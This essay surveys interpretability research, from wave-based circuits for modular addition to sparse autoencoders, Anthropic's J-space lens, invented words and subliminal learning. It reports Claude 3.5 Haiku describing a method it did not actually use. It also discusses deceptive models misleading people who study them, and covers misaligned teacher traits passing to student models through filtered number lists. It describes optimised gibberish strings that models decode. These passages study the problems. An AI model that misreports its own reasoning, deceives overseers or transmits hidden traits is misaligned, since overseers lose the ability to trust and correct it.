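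The same approach explained the sudden improvement. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised the training sums. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it built the wave method, but its performance on unseen sums hardly changed, so test scores alone would not have revealed the new method. It then discarded the memorised answers, under a training rule that penalises large weights, and its test accuracy jumped.

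### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this method the Clock. They trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In one network, they fixed the attention to always weight both inputs equally, and found a different method, which they call the Pizza. Both methods place the numbers on circles. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplication, while the Pizza adds the two points.

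A clock face shows how the Pizza works. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies in the direction of 8. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and 2 and 8 are at opposite ends of a line through the centre. Every answer has a line like this, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a point is on. It can use absolute values for this, because they treat both ends of a line alike and ReLUs compute them easily.

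The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. Using several circles with different frequencies reduces these errors, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with only its main circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right.

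This weakness also helps to identify the method. In a Pizza network, the score for the right answer depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

The Clock's score is the second factor alone. For each circle in the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores. The Clock formula accounted for about 75%, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the network used the Clock method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found the same problem with artificial data built from each method, where one method's patterns explained 81% of the variation in the other method's data. A better test is whether the score for the right answer changes with the difference between the inputs.

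Small design choices determine which method a network learns. Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention and saw a sharp switch from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. The number of frequencies a network uses also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that simple networks without attention used every available frequency, as in the example modulo 7, while transformers used far fewer.

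### One task, three explanations

Researchers can disagree even about networks with the same design and task. The numbers 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, meaning that the rule for combining any two of them meets a few standard conditions. The 120 ways to reorder five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used a general version of the wave method.

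Their explanation comes from representation theory, a branch of mathematics that assigns each element *a* of a group a matrix ρ(*a*), a square table of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for *a* and *b* gives the matrix for the combined element. On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by

trace of ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹),

where *c*⁻¹ is the element that undoes *c*, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If *c* is right, it cancels the combined effect of *a* and *b*, and the trace is as large as it can be. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is twice the Clock's score.

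In the main network trained on reorderings, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the part of the activations that matched the product in the more important family raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Networks that started from different random weights often differed in which families they learned and how many.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks with the same design on the same reorderings. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They concluded that the neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. A neuron might give each of the two inputs one of the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, chosen so that the values add up to zero if the combined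 reordering belongs to a certain class and to some other number if it doesn't. Twenty-five classes, one for each pairing of object and position, are enough to identify the answer.

If the network only uses whether a total is zero, the sign of a nonzero total should not matter. Stander and colleagues tested this by replacing the ReLU, which discards negative totals, with the absolute value, which keeps their size. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix explanation does not predict. Reversing the sign of both inputs' values made no difference, while reversing the sign of only one input's values reduced accuracy to zero.

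Both explanations fit many of the same measurements because a neuron that sorts reorderings into these classes also matches certain families of matrices mathematically. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams had missed part of the structure. In their account, the network stores a small set of vectors, and the matrix for each reordering swaps those vectors among themselves.

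Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program can prove only a low minimum. The program ran three times as fast as trying every input, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of their networks trained on reorderings of five objects. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone, so theirs is the best supported of the three.

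### Helices in language models

Language models, which learn arithmetic from text, also represent numbers with waves. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that each represents a number as a generalised helix. The helix combines a line, on which numbers are ordered by size, with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 and 46 occupy the same point on the circle of period 10 but different points on the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add two numbers by using a version of the Clock algorithm to combine their helices.

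Researchers replaced a model's activations for a number with the point on a fitted helix and checked whether the model could still add. The helix preserved addition better than a standard method of compressing the activations, even for numbers left out of the fitting. The replacement failed when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, so the result doesn't come merely from the curve's flexibility. Removing the helix from a layer hurt addition about as much as removing the entire layer. The helix did not capture everything the models needed for other tasks, so the models must store more information about numbers than the helix contains.

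The way a model divides up text may explain some of these circles. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on addition with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into units. When the answer took up several units of three digits, the models had to compute each unit modulo 1,000 and developed circles. When the whole answer fitted in one unit, several strategies worked, and whether circles appeared depended on the training algorithm.

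### A model's description of its own method

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59 without writing out any steps. They used transcoders, as Monroe and colleagues did for chess. The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates that the total is about 92, and the other computes the last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two gives 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

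When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. This does not match the computation they traced. A likely reason is that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but learned to calculate by predicting correct answers. Nothing in that training requires the explanation to match the calculation. The description is easy to mistake for an account of what the model did because a person could follow it and get the right answer.

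The trace captures only part of the model's computation, and other studies have found that language models do represent carries. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied models adding several numbers at once. On a two-dimensional map of their activations, the points clustered by the next digit of the answer and, within each cluster, by the carry from the column to the right. This shows that the activations contain the carry, though a map can't show how the model uses it. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which mistakes in long additions were often off by one because noise pushed a carry over the boundary between two digits. A model's description of carrying can therefore be wrong about one calculation even if models represent carries in others.

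### Rules of thumb and reused circuits

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single method. In this account, many neurons each recognise a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and raise the scores of matching answers. One neuron responds to results between 4 and 6 and raises the scores of "5", "005" and "05" most. The ten numbers it raises most also include 948 and 891, so even a neuron with a simple label may also do other things.

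This explanation and the helix may partly describe the same computation. A single neuron that responds to every answer ending in 5 looks like a rule of thumb, but its responses also fit a wave with a period of 10. The dispute over reorderings had a similar source. It is still unclear whether a model combines these neurons systematically enough to count as using one method, and the answer may differ between models and kinds of sum.

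*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found one part of a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, that does seem to work in a general way. To work out which month comes six months after August, Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14 in ordinary base 10, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same method for days of the week and hours. A network trained only on months could instead go round a circle of 12. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that just 28 neurons, all in one layer, carry out Llama's addition.

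The result covers only one model, and *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* warns that speaking of "the" addition circuit hides differences between the representations that researchers have grouped together. The waves are a surprising way for a language model to add, but some of their periods come from base 10, a human convention. Nothing about months favours base 10, so the model presumably learned it from the way people write numbers.

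### What made these methods readable

Modular addition has a known right answer for every input, and Nanda and colleagues could test their network on all 12,769 inputs. When they saw a repeating pattern, they could use existing mathematics of waves to work out what to look for next. Their network also had only one layer, and they could remove its parts one at a time. Even so, the analysis took a lot of manual work. Stander and colleagues had similar advantages in studying reorderings, and they also had a complete list of the classes a neuron might use. They still called the project challenging. Researchers studying language models had reason to look for circles because of the earlier work on small networks.

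Researchers can probably understand a network's method less often than these successes suggest, because they are more likely to recognise methods that use familiar mathematics. Of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34.31% passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail how these networks add, and left that for future work.

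## Which features of language models can be named

A language model, unlike a network trained only to add, handles almost any text, so nobody can list beforehand everything it might represent. Researchers therefore extract features automatically and then try to name them. Features that researchers cannot name may represent concepts that people lack, but the extraction method or the labels may also be flawed.

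### Training a sparse autoencoder

The best-known extraction method is the sparse autoencoder, which Gorton and Lewis used on image classifiers. Let *x* be the activations at one layer for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list *f* of feature strengths, then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*f* = σ(*W*₁(*x* − *b*₂) + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂.

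Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights *W* and constants *b* to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *S*(*f*).

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and *S* penalises the use of many features at once. In one common design, JumpReLU, σ sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero, and *S* is a constant *λ* times the number of strengths that remain. Another design, TopK, keeps the *k* largest strengths and needs no penalty.

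Suppose a layer has two neurons, the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constants *b* are zero. The activations (1.2, 1.7) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.7 times the second. Twice the third direction gives (1.2, 1.6), with a squared error of 0.01. If *λ* is 0.1, the exact version has a loss of 0.2 and the approximate one has a loss of 0.11, so training favours the single feature and leaves (0, 0.1) unexplained.

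This procedure does not name the features. To label one, researchers usually collect the passages that activate it most strongly and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They can also look at which tokens the feature makes the model more likely to produce. They score a label by how well another language model can use it to predict which new passages will activate the feature.

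### Claude 3 Sonnet and later tests

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and strengthening it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. For groups such as chemical elements, cities and foods, they found that a dictionary was more likely to have a feature for something that occurs more often in text. A dictionary is therefore most likely to miss features for rare concepts, including any that people have no word for.

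Tests in 2025 were less favourable to sparse autoencoders. *AxBench*, a comparison of methods for steering language models, found that even simple baselines outperformed them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better at detecting harmful requests, and gave its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Researchers still use the method. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to check results from another method. They noted that training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute and that each feature still needs interpreting.

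### The unexplained remainder

Sparse autoencoders with larger dictionaries reconstruct activations more accurately, but the error seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied this remaining error in existing autoencoders for three language models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families, using about 247,000 activations.

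A linear probe on the activations typically accounted for 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of an autoencoder's error. A linear map from the activations accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error itself, depending on the autoencoder. Larger autoencoders did worst on mostly the same passages as smaller ones, so the larger ones' errors are not simply a new set of random mistakes.

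Engels and colleagues then split the error into a part that the linear map could predict and a part that it could not. They think the predictable part includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active features per token was fixed. New autoencoders trained on this part rebuilt it less accurately and produced features that were harder to interpret. The model seems to use the unpredictable part, because leaving it out harmed the model's predictions in proportion to the size of that part.

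This remainder might contain concepts without names, but some of it comes from the autoencoder. Choosing the feature strengths more carefully reduced it very slightly, and adding information from autoencoders at earlier layers reduced it more. The rest could be dense, with many small components present at once. A method that looks for a few active features will miss such components even if they are familiar.

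Sparse autoencoders, which look for single directions, also handle circular features badly. Earlier work led by Engels found that Mistral and Llama represent the days of the week in a circle, and that moving a model's representation around the circle changed its answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. An autoencoder might give each day its own correctly labeled feature, but the seven labels would not show that Sunday is next to Monday, so the dictionary could still miss the human concept of a weekly cycle.

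### Labels for an untrained network

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) compares autoencoders trained on ordinary language models with autoencoders trained on copies of those models with random weights. The automated labels scored similarly for both. A random network has learned nothing about language, but it still turns different words into different activations, so a feature that is active whenever the word "river" appears can get a high-scoring label in either kind of network.

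A high score, like a probe's, therefore doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the model uses it.

The label may also reflect the labeller more than the feature. A language model asked to find a common theme in 20 passages will answer with a phrase from human writing, whatever the passages share. Suppose a feature responds to a mixture of anger, short sentences and a certain kind of punctuation. The labeller might call it "angry complaints", and a second model might use that label to correctly predict how the feature responds to most of the passages. The label would then score well even though it leaves out the part of the feature that has no familiar name.

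Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim describe this as confirmation bias in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). Their example is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. They would rather label its concept "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet identified.

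Hewitt and colleagues also discuss a 2018 result about maps of the pixels that seemed to matter for an image classifier's answer. Neither people nor the available measures could distinguish a trained network's maps from an untrained network's. The usual conclusion is that such maps explain little, but Hewitt and colleagues raise the possibility that the measures cannot describe the trained network's concepts. That needs separate evidence, because useless maps would give the same result.

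### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues found a way to name directions without having anyone interpret examples. For each token in a model's vocabulary, their Jacobian lens finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

A small change to the activations at one layer and position alters the final layer's activations at that position and all later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these rates of change. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 text samples:

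*J* = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_*t*, for all *t*′ ≥ *t*,

where *h*_*t* stands for the activations at position *t* of the chosen layer. They then multiply *J* by *W*ᵤ, the table that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each token. Each row of *W*ᵤ*J* is the direction for one token. The averaging matters because a direction might lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text.

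There are more tokens than dimensions, so sums of these token directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points that are sums of only a few token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest such point, and the remainder is the part outside the J-space.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space has meaningful content in the layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. About 25 token directions are typically active at once in these layers. After subtracting what the same number of random directions would account for, they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations.

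This small share strongly affects what the model reports and infers. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the spider. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

To check whether the J-space matters more than other directions that carry the same concept, the researchers built representations of concepts without the lens and split each one into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically held only 6% to 7% of the variation in one experiment and 10% to 15% in the other. They then swapped one concept for another using each part separately. The table shows how often the answer changed to match the new concept.

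| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item the model has thought of | Answering a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

For the first task, a swap counted as a success if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers, and for the second, the new item had to be the most likely answer. The last row suggests that most of the larger part's effect passes through the J-space later.

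The same direction can serve several purposes. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 192 swaps of countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer ranked first in only 76, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly active in the J-space.

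### What happens outside the J-space

A model can use information without passing it through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

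They found a similar division with line lengths. The model could continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width while no numbers were active in the J-space. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and swapping them changed its answer.

They also removed the ten most active token directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to produce. The heaviest version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a passage barely changed. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold them internally. According to Anthropic, the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does,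 including speaking fluently and recalling simple facts.

The main experiments used Anthropic's models, but the researchers released their code. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face blog post, reproduces a small example on an open model.

The lens's most important limit for studying non-human concepts is that it can find only concepts that have a name. Each direction belongs to one token, so even "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. An abstract idea without a word might spread across many tokens or not appear at all. At some positions, the researchers could not interpret the most active tokens. They do not know whether these were noise, concepts without single-token names, or meaningful content that they failed to recognise.

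Activity outside the J-space is not necessarily strange, either. Only a small share of sparse autoencoder features line up with the J-space, and the others mostly handle syntax and bookkeeping, such as tracking position in a text. Linguists and programmers have words for much of this. But most of a concept's own representation also lies outside the J-space, so a word from the lens identifies only the part that drives reports and reasoning.

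### Teaching a model a new word

If existing words fit a model's concepts badly, people could invent better words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose new words to give models precise versions of human concepts and to let people refer to machine concepts.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, keeping all other weights fixed. Each training example has a prompt containing the new word, a preferred response and a rejected one, so the word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. The model behaves exactly as before on prompts without the word.

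The three experiments all used versions of Google's Gemma, and two of them taught the model a new word for a human concept. One word meant obeying a requested length. The original model never met the requested lengths on the test prompts, but it did so much more often with the new word. The other word meant variety. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word brought the model much closer to random guessing.

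In the third experiment, the researchers trained a word for Gemma's own sense of "good". They had Gemma score its own responses and trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for an "extremely good" one in this sense, and refused to help when asked for an "extremely not good" one. It gave 50 "good" responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5, and 50 "not good" responses an average of 3.2. The word captured some of Gemma's preferences, but it is easy to say in English that Gemma scores rich language high and refusals low.

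Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept a new word could name may also have a longer description, but argue that the description could be too cumbersome to use, as if people had to define "house" every time they mentioned one. They also accept that having a word for something does not mean understanding it.

### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words in Gemma-3-4B for seven simple behaviors, such as flattery, wrong answers and short answers. When asked to explain the words, the model described the one for wrong answers as meaning "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers", although the training included no such descriptions.

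To check an explanation, researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the behavior returned. The new words reproduced an average of 92% of the difference between the model's normal responses and the training examples. Detailed explanations reproduced 83%, and the best single-word synonyms reproduced 39%.

Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, wrote the detailed explanations by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, so the labeller problem applies here too. One new word made Gemma use "like" more often. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini's explanation of this word came from the extra uses of "like" in the answers, not from any description of the tendency.

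In an informal experiment, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word for single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms because they seem unrelated to human readers but affect models in the same way.

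Later results suggest that the new words' starting embeddings partly explain some of these synonyms. Each new word began as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, and several of the synonyms resemble that ordinary word.

| Habit | Starting word | Synonyms the model gave, with share of the habit each reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | accurate | exact (36%), precise (48%), identical (57%) |
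| Flattery | single | unmatched (17%), unrivaled (25%), unique (17%) |
| Wrong answers | single | small (14%), tiny (24%), little (14%) |

Gemma's descriptions may have reflected the remaining meaning of "single" or "accurate" as well as what training had added. The synonyms changed its behaviour, but that does not make them machine-only. The study did not test how people would respond if asked for a "lack answer", and many might guess that it should be short. Google made both Gemma and Gemini, so their agreement is limited evidence about language models in general.

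The researchers also gave Gemma a new word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. This is a better candidate for an unfamiliar concept, because people can understand the definition but probably could not sort answers by it. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The researchers also trained this word together with words for short answers and for answers containing more numbers, and prompts could combine them.

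### Models as teachers

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should help people understand them through conversation. The model takes the initiative over several exchanges, tracks what the person knows and misunderstands, and adapts its explanations to help the person better understand how it works. They call this agentic interpretability and contrast it with inspective interpretability, which examines a network's internals without its cooperation.

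The paper reports no experiments. One of its hypothetical examples extends Schut and colleagues' work, in which grandmasters had to study AlphaZero's moves without any explanation. In it, a chess program that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term plans, introduce a new word for an unfamiliar concept, and choose puzzles that lead up to that concept.

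Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such teaching would be hard to evaluate, because what the model says about a concept depends on each person's replies. They suggest using other language models in place of people for some tests, but still want to measure practical results, such as whether someone can debug a model faster.

A more serious objection is that a model may mislead the people it teaches. Kim and colleagues agree that their approach may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives successfully, and that inspecting the network may be better where safety is at stake. They suggest that researchers combine the two by altering a model's activations during the conversation and asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves.

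A model can also mislead unintentionally, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the one. Researchers knew the description was wrong only because they had traced the calculation. A student would find such an error even harder to notice when learning a concept that people do not yet have.

Schut and colleagues measured whether students performed better on new problems. This helps check whether a student has learned something that works, but it cannot confirm that the model uses the concept it taught. Gurnee and colleagues' results also suggest that what a model can report depends on the J-space, while much of its processing happens elsewhere. A cooperative model might therefore explain its intermediate conclusions well but explain the automatic processing behind them poorly.

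## Text that means more to a language model than to a reader

Asking Gemma for a "lack answer" made it write less, although people don't ordinarily use "lack" to ask for brevity. Researchers have found larger gaps between a text's effect on a language model and what a reader sees in it. Such text might express a concept that people don't have, or it might be an unusual code for a familiar concept or a statistical trace that changes a model's behaviour without meaning anything.

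### Strings that look like noise

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, took ordinary text and searched for gibberish that a model could translate back into it. For an original text *S*, the search tries to find the string *x* that maximises

Σ log *P*ₘ(*S* | *x*, *t*), summed over models *m* and tasks *t*.

*P*ₘ(*S* | *x*, *t*) is the probability that model *m* writes *S* when given *x* and a task *t*, such as translating *x* into natural language. Duan and colleagues ran the search on two small models at once, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, to make the strings less dependent on either one. The search starts with the original words in random order, mixed with exclamation marks. At each step, it uses the models' gradients to find promising replacements for each token, tries many versions with one token changed, and keeps the best.

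In one example, a problem about a girl who collects starfish became a string that includes "algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly. seastar collected". The researchers then asked models plain-English questions about such strings. They used 100 texts that stated facts about invented companies and people, so that models could not answer from memory, and 100 easy mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the original text, the shuffled starting point and the final string.

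| Model | Facts: original | Facts: shuffled | Facts: final | Maths: original | Maths: shuffled | Maths: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (used in search) | 89 | 55 | 93 | 85 | 20 | 42 |
| Vicuna-7B (used in search) | 96 | 40 | 86 | 63 | 12 | 20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 99 | 29 | 63 | 58 | 18 | 50 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98 | 35 | 65 | 97 | 21 | 41 |
| Llama-3-70B | 97 | 73 | 93 | 100 | 38 | 75 |
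| GPT-3.5 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 91 | 32 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 61 | 88 | 95 | 25 | 53 |

The strings also worked for five models that weren't used in the search, so they don't depend on a glitch in one network. On the invented facts, those five models averaged 54% with shuffled words alone, probably because the answer was often a name that was still in the text. On the mathematics problems, they averaged 27% with shuffled words and 54% with the final strings, so the final strings must convey something about how the words fit together. The models still did far better on the original problems, averaging 88%.

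Duan and colleagues think models pick out the original words and work out their order. Removing a token that came from the original text usually changed the model's final activations more than removing any other token. As a model read the question, its activations for the string became more like its activations for the original. The strings worked much worse when the researchers excluded the original words from the search.

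They argue that the strings contain more than keywords, because models did worse with a version that kept only the most influential 70% of the original tokens. That comparison is unfair in at least the example they print, because the shortened problem is missing a number needed to solve it. The study also reports no test of human readers. A patient person who noticed the starfish, the arms and the numbers 7, 5 and 14 in the full string might solve the problem too. The strings are best described as a partly non-human code for human concepts, with much of the original English still in it.

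Models can also learn from these strings. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 instructions and answers, with the instructions made unreadable and the answers left in English. A judge model preferred their responses to those of normally trained models 47% to 52% of the time, where 50% means equal quality. However, the models learned much of this from the English answers. On a broader test, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training with either normal or unreadable instructions, and 58.2% with blank ones. The gap was wider for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with unreadable instructions and 63.1% with blank ones.

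In another experiment that better isolates the effect of the strings, four models trained on unreadable mathematics problems averaged 31.8% on new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% after training on ordinary versions. The strings therefore share some regularities that a model can learn.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a language model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they call subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a second copy of the same model, the student, on the results without showing it the instruction. According to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026), a student based on GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up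 from 12%. Science in Poland reports similar results for eagles, oaks and redwoods.

Filtering the data does not prevent this. In a later version of the experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) kept only replies consisting of whole numbers below 1,000 with consistent separators. Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers they had trained to behave harmfully. According to MeteoWeb, they removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but some students still called for violence or crime.

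The effect is less reliable in models whose weights are public. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. The strength of the effect depended on the size of the addition, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the opening instruction. They trained one student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under the instruction "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI". When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% under an instruction that identified it as Qwen, so it had not learned a general liking for wolves from the numbers.

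### The gradient argument

Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the starting weights that the teacher and student share. Suppose a network has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls is *a* + *b*, and its output on number lists is *a* + 2*b*. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights to 1, which also changes its number output from 0 to 3. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to match the teacher's number output of 3. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output, so *b* rises twice as fast as *a*, and the student ends up with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.2. Its preference for owls is now 1.8, close to the teacher's 2, although nothing in its training concerned owls.

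More generally, if the teacher has moved only slightly from the shared starting point, a small step that makes the student's outputs more like the teacher's cannot move the student's weights opposite to the direction the teacher's weights moved. In a network with different starting weights, the change that reproduces the teacher's numbers need not be related to owls. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof applies only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned.

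In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested those later steps with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

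At 78% of the training steps, the student's update pointed at least slightly in a direction that also improved digit recognition. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the aligned part of each update, accuracy fell to 10%, even though the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small alignment therefore accounts for nearly all of the effect in these networks.

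The argument assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in the owl experiment only its instructions had. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that an instruction to love cats acts much like a steering vector, a fixed list of values added to the model's activations. Removing this vector from the teacher while keeping the instruction stopped the numbers it generated from passing on the preference. Adding the vector without the instruction was enough for the numbers to pass it on.

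Training on the numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new preference. The vector makes the model favour cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. The student is trained only on the numbers, but it learns the vector and so acquires both effects. For some animals, including frogs and giraffes, adding the vector to an untrained model did not change its stated preference, and training on those teachers' numbers did not pass on the preference either. Random vectors also passed from teacher to student, but produced no recognisable trait.

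### How much depends on a shared start

Early studies found the effect almost only between copies of the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows the share of students whose preference was stronger than every control's and, for those students, the median gain in the probability of naming the animal.

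| Teacher and student | Stronger than every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

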